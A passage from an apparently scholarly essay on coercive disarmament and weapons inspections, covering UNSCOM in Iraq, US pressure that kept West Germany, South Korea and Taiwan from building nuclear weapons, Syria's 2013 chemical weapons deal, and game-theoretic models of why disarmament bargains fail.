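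The council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, though UNSCOM chose which undeclared sites to visit. Johan Molander, who took part in the work, writes in his chapter of Tanner's book that UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, made the decisions alone and answered only to the council. No government had a vote on where the inspectors went, whereas Britain and France had had one in the 1920s.

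Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors for years while hiding a large enrichment programme, which it expanded after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors pursued trucks carrying calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. In September officials trapped a team in a Baghdad car park to stop it leaving with documents about bomb design. The American consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors might overlook a plant that worked on an unfamiliar principle. Similarly, UNSCOM had satellite photographs of the calutron programme but could not interpret them until an informant explained them.

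In 1991 UNSCOM and the IAEA sent 23 missions to about 120 sites in Iraq. The IAEA shipped out the last of Iraq's highly enriched uranium in 1994, and by the end of 1998 UNSCOM counted more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents destroyed under its supervision. The threat of force backed this work. Early in 1992 Iraq refused to destroy equipment for making missiles. It gave way after American warships moved in the Gulf, and also declared some missiles and chemical warheads it had been hiding.

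Saddam Hussein had meanwhile destroyed other, undeclared weapons in secret, along with many of the records, which made his compliance almost impossible to prove. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's book, draws on recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured in 2003. They show that he first thought of restarting the nuclear programme, then ordered his officials to carry out the destruction. He expected the inspections to be short. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes, advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew. "I have given them everything," Saddam complained in August 1991, and said the Americans had not given him even a piece of bread in return.

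### Sanctions and the breakdown of 1998

Before the war Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals, so the sanctions severely harmed ordinary Iraqis. They also produced concessions. In November 1993 Iraq accepted permanent monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, in the hope of immediate relief, but none came. France and Russia favoured lifting sanctions a little at a time to reward partial compliance, but the United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament first. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to exploit this division, and had to withdraw them.

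Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told UN inspectors about Iraq's biological weapons and its 1990 crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. Iraq hurriedly admitted everything it thought he knew and led the inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm. A later CIA review judged this a genuine attempt to tell the truth. At the time, the disclosures convinced Western governments that Iraq was skilled at deception, and Kamil's statement that the weapons no longer existed received much less attention.

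UNSCOM now began to investigate Iraq's concealment methods, which took inspectors to Saddam's palaces and to the services that guarded him. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. Saddam told his advisers several times that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

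Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. It promised to resume in November, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but then obstructed the inspectors again. UNSCOM withdrew them on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. The United States meant the strikes to punish Iraq for obstruction, but afterwards Saddam refused to let any inspectors return. He complained that Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of the resolutions in three years and might need ten more years for the rest. The Allies had found a similar shortfall in Germany and eventually decided to ignore it.

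### The inspections of 2002–03 and the invasion

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush was much less willing to tolerate doubts about Iraq. American troops began to gather near its borders, and in November 2002 the Security Council offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply in Resolution 1441. Saddam let the inspectors back in that month. This is strong evidence that a threat of invasion could achieve what sanctions alone had not, and Pauly concedes that his theory, which emphasises believable promises, does not explain the inspectors' return.

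UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but it did find missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range, which Iraq began to destroy. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Blix said Iraq had not accounted for old materials such as anthrax, and estimated that the remaining work would take months.

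The Bush administration did not think it had months to wait. The Pentagon had told the White House that the troops could not stay ready to fight in the region through the summer heat. Inspection takes time, but a threat that depends on keeping a large army in the desert cannot be sustained indefinitely. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the invasion began on the 20th.

By then the demand had changed from disarmament to Saddam's departure, and Bush had privately said that the army would go in even if Saddam left. If Bush had decided on war as early as the summer of 2002, as some of his officials believed, the inspections could never have prevented it. Joseph Stieb's review of the debate, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), contrasts scholars who think the administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists with others who think it wanted to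 preserve and extend American dominance. Better evidence of disarmament might have mattered on the first view but would have made little difference on the second.

The invaders found no stockpiles. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, a large CIA-led team under Charles Duelfer, published the fullest account of what had happened to Iraq's weapons. The Duelfer report concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by 1996. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to rebuild at least some of his weapons once sanctions ended. American soldiers later found several thousand chemical shells and rockets, but these were left over from the 1980s.

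### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Saddam Hussein lost power over weapons he did not have, even though his government had publicly and privately denied having them. These denials weaken the popular explanation that he was bluffing, letting Iran and his enemies at home believe he still had the weapons. He did fear Iran, but Pauly found no new support for this theory in the captured records.

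Braut-Hegghammer (2020) offers a better explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*. Each new admission would make the council less likely to lift sanctions by proving earlier declarations false, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Saddam's subordinates made matters worse because they often did not know what they were allowed to reveal and feared his anger if they revealed too much. One of Iraq's leading biologists told American interrogators that her team had kept quiet about where it dumped anthrax in 1991 because the site was near one of Saddam's palaces. Pauly agrees about the confusion but puts more blame on the United States, which gave Iraq little reason to think honesty would bring relief.

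Saddam's concern for his own safety explains much of the obstruction after 1995. The organisations that had hidden weapons documents also protected him from assassins and coups, and the CIA had supported plots against him. American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. Iraqi leaders therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out of the palaces even if there were no weapons there. The same trade-off between transparency and security had arisen in 1946, but in Iraq the ruler's life was at stake as well as his country's defences.

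I think these explanations fit different years. Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 removed the best evidence that it had disarmed. Fear of longer sanctions kept officials silent until 1995, and fear for Saddam's life caused many of the later confrontations. By 2002 Saddam was cooperating more, but he had nothing left to hand over.

American officials also learned very little from inspections that found nothing. Let h be an official's estimate of the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and m the chance that inspectors would miss them. After a search that finds nothing, the estimate should fall to

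hm / (hm + 1 − h)

If h, the probability that Iraq is hiding weapons, is 0.9 and m, the probability that a search would miss them, is 0.5, one search that finds nothing lowers h to about 0.82, and five independent searches lower it to 0.22. But an official who thinks Iraqis are brilliant deceivers might set m at 0.9, and then five searches lower h only to 0.84. Project Syndicate's *Inspecting Iraq*, an opinion article published shortly before Iraq's declaration of December 2002, predicted a flood of information "about everything but the actual weapons". To a reader who expected that, a truthful declaration and a false one would have looked much the same.

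### Control and continuing pressure

The two inspection regimes had similar powers and lasted about equally long, but ended in opposite errors.

| | Germany, 1919–27 | Iraq, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anywhere in Germany, but not the Soviet Union | Anywhere in Iraq, with aerial surveillance; disputes over palaces |
| Duration | About seven and a half years, with a long interruption | About seven and a half years, then under four months |
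| Division among enforcers | France wanted strict enforcement, Britain an early end | The United States and Britain wanted strict enforcement, France and Russia gradual relief |
| Reason to hide | To prepare for a larger army | At first to keep a nuclear option, later to escape sanctions and protect Saddam |
| Outcome | The Allies certified disarmament that was incomplete | The United States invaded over weapons that no longer existed |

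Germany's disarmament could not last without outside pressure. Most Germans considered the arms limits humiliating, and their neighbours stayed armed, so any German government had a motive to escape the limits. The Allies could have kept inspectors and troops in Germany for longer, but British voters did not want to pay for this and French ministers could not do it alone. Staying longer would also have deepened the resentment that made pressure necessary.

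Iraq did not rebuild its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in the four years after December 1998, when no inspectors worked there. But it remained under other pressure. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-1*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, describes how, until the invasion, the United States maintained no-fly zones over the country, supported sanctions and occasionally bombed it. If Duelfer's team was right about Saddam's intentions, control would probably have failed soon after the sanctions ended, unless monitors had stayed and the Security Council had been willing to act on their reports. Resolution 687 had described Iraqi disarmament as a step towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq's neighbours never agreed on one, so Saddam's original reasons for wanting such weapons remained.

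West Germany's experience after the Second World War was different. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory and accepted limits on other arms, which inspectors from a western European alliance checked. In return, the occupation ended and West Germany could rearm as an ally. According to Tanner, these controls lasted until 1986. The Allied troops who had conquered the country stayed, but West Germans now relied on them for protection against the Soviet Union and had much less to gain by breaking the rules.

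## Pressure on allies and weaker states

By the time West Germany renounced nuclear weapons in 1954, it was becoming an American ally. The United States could now press it by threatening to withdraw protection, rather than by searching its factories as an occupier would. American governments used that threat, or milder versions of it, on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and all three ended up without nuclear weapons and under inspection. Syria, a weak adversary with no American protection to lose, gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013 under threat of air strikes.

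### West Germany

West Germany's 1954 pledge not to make nuclear weapons applied only to its own territory, which left it free to buy them or help make them elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958 the country's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks.

Bonn was interested in nuclear weapons even though the United States had a treaty commitment to defend West Germany, kept hundreds of thousands of troops there, and gave German soldiers physical access to American nuclear weapons. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from this case that a guarantee may not be enough to stop an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally. No government can be sure its protector will still be willing to fight in twenty years,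 so a frightened ally wants both the guarantee and its own bomb. Twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to Gerzhoy's count, which Miller (2016) repeats in a review of the article, *Article Review 50*.

In November 1961 President Kennedy asked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer whether he still stood by the 1954 pledge. He also told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. American officials grew more worried in January 1963, when Adenauer signed a treaty of friendship with de Gaulle, who was building a French nuclear force.

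The Americans combined the threat with promises to keep their troops in Germany and to consult Bonn on strategy. They also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. When President Johnson dropped the proposal, West German leaders again showed interest in nuclear weapons. Miller takes this as a sign that the proposal had been important in reassuring them, and objects that Gerzhoy doesn't specify how much reassurance an ally needs.

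West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 28 November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. It gave up nuclear weapons from any source, which closed the gap in the 1954 pledge. Euratom and the IAEA have jointly inspected its nuclear industry since then. The country kept its reactors and an enrichment plant and remained under American protection, so it gave up much less than the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan.

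### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea, over the strong objections of President Park Chung-hee. Park concluded that Washington might abandon him if its wider strategy required it. In late 1974 he authorised Project 890, a secret programme to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and his officials negotiated with France for a reprocessing plant to supply the plutonium.

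American diplomats worked this out in the autumn of 1974. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) uses declassified cables to trace the dispute over the French plant. South Korean officials called it a training facility. When their ambassador in Washington said it was too small to matter for weapons, an American official replied that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

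International rules did not forbid the plant. South Korea had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the spring of 1975, partly because Canada made this a condition for selling it a reactor, and in September the IAEA's board approved safeguards for the French deal. But the United States went beyond what the treaty required and objected to any plutonium plant in South Korea, however well inspected. South Korean officials resented this, especially because Japan was buying a larger plant from France and had not yet ratified the treaty.

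The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that South Korea was risking a loan for its second large power reactor, Kori-2, and future nuclear cooperation. According to a memorandum held by the National Security Archive, the reactor credits were worth $249 million. In September and October 1975 the South Korean government refused to cancel, but it gave way in January 1976.

Most accounts credit American pressure for Seoul's withdrawal, but *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) also describes France's role. The French atomic energy commission wanted the sale, but President Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers and didn't want to be seen cancelling a contract on Washington's orders. He delayed approval and asked the Americans to make Seoul withdraw. Seoul held out while it thought the French might deliver, and sought compensation for giving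 up the purchase. By this account, the American threat worked once France had sided with the United States.

Project 890 continued for most of another year. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, describe how American officials told Park's ministers that the programme endangered the alliance itself, and Park suspended it in December 1976. In a 1978 study, the CIA also attributed the suspension to the project's poor progress, since squabbling and incompetence had held back the warhead team. Park had meanwhile received some reassurance from the American response to a clash in August 1976, when North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in a dispute over a poplar tree in the demilitarised zone. The United States sent warships and daily bomber flights while its troops cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon report that this response exceeded Park's expectations.

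Later changes in American policy visibly affected South Korea's weapons work. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea, and in September the country resumed its missile work. In June 1978 the CIA found no weapons design under way, but researchers were still trying to keep the option open. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980 and needed American support, scrapped what was left of the program. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) dates the settlement to 1981, when the Reagan administration promised to maintain troop levels and Chun agreed to direct nuclear research to civilian purposes.

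Verification consisted of IAEA safeguards and an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. It was good enough to prevent a weapons programme but missed smaller-scale work. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000. Both quantities were far too small for a bomb, and the government itself disclosed the uranium work after accepting the additional protocol.

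### Taiwan

Taiwan had even more reason to fear abandonment, because President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and the United States began moving towards recognising the Communist government there. Later that year American intelligence agencies judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a bomb. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada that could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. India used the same type of reactor for its 1974 explosion.

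*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a series of Taiwanese promises that Washington had to check. In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister said his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. Three years later the Americans had what they called conclusive evidence of a secret effort to obtain the technology. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo then promised to stop all reprocessing and offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear industry. In early 1977 an American team and an IAEA inspector found more suspicious work, and Chiang accepted American demands to redirect the research. In 1978 the visitors found signs of secret uranium enrichment, and he gave another assurance. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

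The United States openly threatened to end nuclear cooperation, on which Taiwan's power stations relied. American officials had less need to mention military protection, since Taiwan was well aware that it depended on it. In return for its support, the United States got access that no international inspectorate had. American experts visited repeatedly, and the CIA recruited sources inside the nuclear research institute. The IAEA also kept inspecting under arrangements with Washington, although Taiwan's government had lost its place in the agency after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing.

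In January 1988 the CIA smuggled Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, out of Taiwan. American officials then found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, that violated the earlier understandings. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Chiang had just died, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to dismantle the cell, shut down the Canadian reactor and sign a new renunciation. Taiwan also handed over the reactor's heavy water, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). The United States had already reduced the material available for bombs by shipping spent fuel from the reactor to America, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* describes.

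Taiwan was small, exposed and dependent on American arms and fuel, yet it kept American officials uncertain about its nuclear programme for fifteen years. The pressure worked because those officials kept returning; a single inspection in 1973 or a single promise in 1976 would have left the programme intact. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) concluded from the case that Washington was unlikely to succeed quickly with Iran.

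### Why a protector's threat is strong

A protector that threatens to withdraw its expensive protection can carry out the threat without fighting. The ally would then lose its defence against an enemy it already fears. An ally that complies, like the French in the Aosta Valley in 1945, need not fear that the protector will attack it afterwards. The main danger is that the protector will leave anyway.

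This changes the meaning of two terms in the inequality Y + rX < pW, by which a state decides whether to yield. For an ally, p is the chance that the protector leaves if it refuses to disarm, and r is the chance that the protector leaves even if it complies. The loss from abandonment is roughly the same in either case, so X equals W, and the ally yields if

Y < (p − r)W

The effect of a threat to abandon an ally depends on how much compliance would reduce the chance of abandonment. If the ally would lose 30 by giving up the bomb and 100 by being abandoned, it yields only if complying reduces that chance by more than 0.3. If it thinks the troops will leave regardless, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

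Park's conduct fits this fairly well. He started the programme after an American withdrawal he could not have prevented, and suspended it after the Americans showed they would stay. His government restarted the missile work after Carter ordered another withdrawal. In 1975 two National Security Council staff members warned Henry Kissinger that stopping the French sale would leave "the basic incentives" for a bomb in place, because the United States could not provide the long-term guarantees South Korea wanted. A protector that threatens to leave too often or too publicly strengthens those incentives, because it confirms the fear that led the ally to want a bomb.

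Allies are also easier to inspect. South Korea and Taiwan had secrets to keep from American visitors, but those visitors were not gathering information for an American attack. The transparency-security trade-off that ruined the talks of 1946 was therefore mild. The protector can also maintain the threat of withdrawing troops and reactor fuel for decades at little extra cost, because it provides them for other reasons. Control in these cases continued after each confrontation ended, but it has never been tested by the end of the alliance.

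France and Britain show the limits of pressuring allies. Both built nuclear weapons while allied with the United States, Britain eventually with American help. They depended less on the United States than West Germany did, and Washington had not yet decided that it wanted to stop allies as well as enemies from building the bomb.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that economic sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes, so judging them by their visible failures is misleading. Those failures have given sanctions a poor reputation. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite them, and sanctions on Iran did not stop it from enriching uranium.

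In his account, the threat became credible in the late 1970s. Congress passed amendments in 1976 and 1977, sponsored by Senators Stuart Symington and John Glenn, that cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing equipment without adequate safeguards. Governments that depended on American trade, aid or protection could now see what they would lose by pursuing a weapons programme, and chose not to. Those that still pursued one were mostly isolated and had little American business to lose. Sanctions failed against them, so the record of sanctions consists mostly of failures and leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. The same selection problem distorts counts of military threats.

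Deterred programmes leave almost no trace, so Miller looks for indirect evidence of them. He analyses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiles data on American non-proliferation sanctions, and studies South Korea and Taiwan in detail. If he is right, countries that depended on the United States should have become less likely to start programmes after the late 1970s, while other countries changed little. Suppose that 2 per cent of each group started a programme in an average year before the laws, and that afterwards the rate fell to 0.5 per cent for dependent countries but stayed at 2 per cent for the others. A general decline in the appeal of nuclear weapons would have lowered both rates, so the gap would be evidence that sanctions deterred programmes.

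Miller's statistical results support this pattern, and he finds no comparable success in halting programmes already under way. South Korea and Taiwan gave in under pressure, but they had started their programmes before American threats were believable and were too dependent to resist once the threats became believable. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, a scholars' discussion of Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

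But several other things changed at about the same time. The main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment in the mid-1970s, and most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries with close ties to America were likely to buy their reactors from these exporters, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the effect of struggling to find a seller. The political scientist Etel Solingen has argued that governments whose economic plans relied on world trade had their own reasons to avoid the bomb. Few countries have started a nuclear weapons programme, so a handful of cases can shift the estimates.

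Taiwan's hot cell is also a problem for the argument. Taiwan was about as dependent as a country could be, yet it resumed forbidden work a decade after the threat supposedly became credible. The United States had also shown that it would make exceptions. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over enrichment, then resumed the aid two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller is probably right about the direction of the effect, but his evidence cannot show precisely how many bombs the threat prevented.

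A threat that deters dependent states does little to sway a hostile government that has already suffered the threatened penalty. In those cases, Miller (2019) recommends providing prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a bargain is struck, and sometimes also lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes.

### The threat to strike Syria

Syria had almost no trade with the United States to lose in 2013. It was two years into a civil war, and its president, Bashar al-Assad, held one of the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons, which Syria had built mainly as a counterweight to Israel's nuclear weapons. President Obama had said in August 2012 that moving or using the chemical weapons would cross a "red line".

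On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, while other counts were as low as a few hundred. United Nations inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin but were not authorised to say who had fired it. The United States, Britain and France blamed Assad.

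Obama prepared air strikes, but support was weak. On 29 August the British Parliament voted against taking part. Two days later Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, and he might well have lost that vote. On 9 September a journalist asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad wasn't about to do it. Within hours the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly proposed the same thing. Obama and President Putin had already discussed the idea, so Kerry's answer was less accidental than it looked. Syria accepted, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote.

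On 14 September Kerry and Lavrov agreed a framework in Geneva, and Syria applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors check declarations and watch members destroy their stocks. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of nerve agents have civilian uses. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another.

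The Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September in Resolution 2118. If Syria failed to comply, the council would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. Imposing them would have required another vote, which Russia could veto. Gromyko had sought much the same veto over enforcement in 1946.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The work of removing and destroying them ran late, but most of it was finished within a year, while the country was at war.

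| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's first declaration | 21 September 2013 | On time |
| Destruction of production and mixing equipment | 1 November 2013 | 31 October 2013 |
| Removal of the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | June 2014 (first shipment on 7 January) |
| Removal of the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Destruction of all declared chemicals | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

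Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships took them away. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about 600 tonnes of them at sea, including the main ingredient for sarin. Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

### Why Assad agreed

The American threat alone does not explain this well. Congress might have refused to authorise a strike, and Kerry had promised an "unbelievably small" operation, so both p and W were modest. Assad could still yield because Y was modest too. He was fighting rebels with artillery, aircraft and foreign militias, and could win without sarin. The demand did not threaten his hold on power. The Obama administration had said since 2011 that he should go, but the Geneva framework did not require it, and for the next nine months the inspectors needed his government to stay in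 place and escort the convoys. This gave him some protection when he had good reason to doubt Western promises, since NATO aircraft had helped to overthrow Libya's Muammar Gaddafi two years earlier.

Russia had more influence over Assad than the United States did. It supplied him with weapons and vetoed resolutions against him, so he had to take its advice seriously and had less reason to suspect a trap. Putin wanted to prevent an American attack on his client and to show that Washington had to deal with him. He may also have worried that Islamist rebels would capture the chemical weapons. Putin was willing to press Assad only while those weapons gave the United States a pretext for bombing.

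The existing Chemical Weapons Convention saved months of bargaining over definitions, procedures and who would inspect. It also made compliance less humiliating for Syria, because the treaty had 189 other members and Russia and the United States were still destroying their own stocks under it. By contrast, a government that gives up nuclear weapons work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty does so while five other members keep their weapons.

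Assad could also finish much of what was demanded of him. Observers could watch the chemicals leave by ship, as with the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he could not easily replace hundreds of tonnes of ingredients. But the convention also required him to declare everything and never to use poison gas again, and the threat had to last to enforce these obligations.

### What Syria kept

Chlorine attacks began in Syria in the spring of 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that no country has to give up, although the convention forbids using it as a weapon. On 4 April 2017 an aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin had probably been made with an ingredient from its old stockpile.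 Syria had either hidden some of it or made more.

OPCW specialists began questioning Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. The government amended it repeatedly, adding research sites and chemicals it had left out. By late 2024 the specialists had opened 26 lines of inquiry and resolved only seven. No OPCW member state used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

Russia now protected Assad from the consequences of using chemical weapons. In November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation that had blamed him for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The United States responded outside the Security Council. It fired 59 cruise missiles after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and in April 2018 it joined Britain and France in a larger strike after chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. Reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards, though by then the government had also recaptured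 most of the suburbs where it had used gas. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Within days, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from the new rulers. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. He visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new government promised full cooperation. In March it took an OPCW team to five places, including some that Assad had never declared and some that looters or bombs had already damaged. That month Arias told members that more than 100 sites beyond the declared ones might have been part of the programme. In October 2025 the OPCW's executive council approved a faster procedure for destroying any chemical weapons where inspectors found them.

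Eleven years of threats, strikes and votes did not produce a complete account of the Syrian programme. Inspectors got access to undeclared sites, and to people who had worked on the weapons, only after Syria had a government with no reason to protect Assad's secrets.

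## Why threats need believable promises

Assad could win his war without the chemical weapons he gave up. But a government that gives up a weapon it needs for defence becomes easier to attack, and the coercer may return with further demands. Even a coercer that intends to make no more demands cannot bind its successors. The commitment problem is therefore worst for the weapons a government most needs to defend itself.

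### How disarming changes the bargain

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides could usually do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would produce. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) reviews the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why states often fail to reach such agreements. One is that each side may misjudge the other, because both have reasons to bluff. Another is that the two sides may not trust each other to keep an agreement. Powell shows that this lack of trust can cause war even when each state knows exactly how strong and determined the other is. This happens when the balance of power shifts far and fast. A state that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight now, because next year its rival will have little reason to honour a generous settlement.

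Giving up a source of strength can cause such a shift. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. Pauly adds the slower example of Hawaii, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876 and came to depend on American sugar buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

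An invented example shows how the problem can defeat a bargain. Suppose a coercer and a target divide something worth 1 in each of ten periods. If they fight now, the target wins everything with probability 0.4, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a period. Fighting is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a period to the target, or 3.0 in total, and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period to the coercer, or 5.0 in total. If they agreed to give the target 0.4 in every period, the target would get 4.0 and the coercer 6.0, so both should prefer that settlement to war.

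But the coercer wants the target to disarm. Once it has, its chance of winning a war falls to 0.1, and the coercer could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a period by fighting. From then on the coercer will leave the target at most 0.2, whatever it promised earlier. Even if the target receives everything in the first period, yielding is worth at most

1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

This is less than 3.0, so the target resists, although both sides would have done better under the settlement.

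More generally, let u be the target's chance of winning now, v its chance after disarming, c the cost of war to each side and T the number of periods. The target refuses if

T(u − c) > 1 + (T − 1)(v + c)

Over many periods the first payment hardly matters, and the target refuses if u − v is greater than 2c, meaning that it would lose more by disarming than the two sides together would save by avoiding war.

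| Illustrative case | u | v | Value of fighting | Value of yielding, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Refuses |
| Coercer is stronger now, but not later | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2.8 | Yields |
| Coercer is stronger now and later | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.35 | Refuses |
| Target keeps some capability | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 3.25 | Yields |

A military build-up can therefore fail even if it makes the threat more frightening, because it also makes the target more vulnerable after disarming. These figures also rest on assumptions favorable to the coercer. In the basic example, a disarmed target would gain nothing by fighting, so a coercer that bargained as hard as it could would leave the target nothing after the first period.

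Pauly separates this long-term danger from the more immediate fear that the coercer will carry out its original threat despite compliance. The coercer may have other demands, or another hostile state may attack anyway. Complying may also reveal secrets that provide a new reason to punish the target. In Pauly's account, the United States and Britain overcame these fears in Libya.

### Libya's bargain of 2003

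In the 1980s the United States gave Muammar Gaddafi little reason to comply with its demands. In 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists killed American soldiers in Berlin, American aircraft bombed one of his homes. He took this as an attempt to remove him, and said afterwards that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb to defend themselves. In 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. For the next decade the victims' families made it politically difficult for any American government to negotiate with him.

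Progress began when Washington and London separated their demands. In 1998 they offered to suspend United Nations sanctions if Libya surrendered two Lockerbie suspects for trial, while American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi still feared that prosecutors would use the trial against his government. According to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?*, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, passed on assurances that prosecutors would not do so. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks with the Americans and British began the next month.

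Libya kept buying nuclear equipment during these talks. Around the end of 2001 it paid between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology. In early 2003 Gaddafi's son Seif approached British intelligence about the weapons, and negotiations began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Gaddafi suspected a trap and told his foreign minister that the Western governments would "laugh at us and document that we have WMD".

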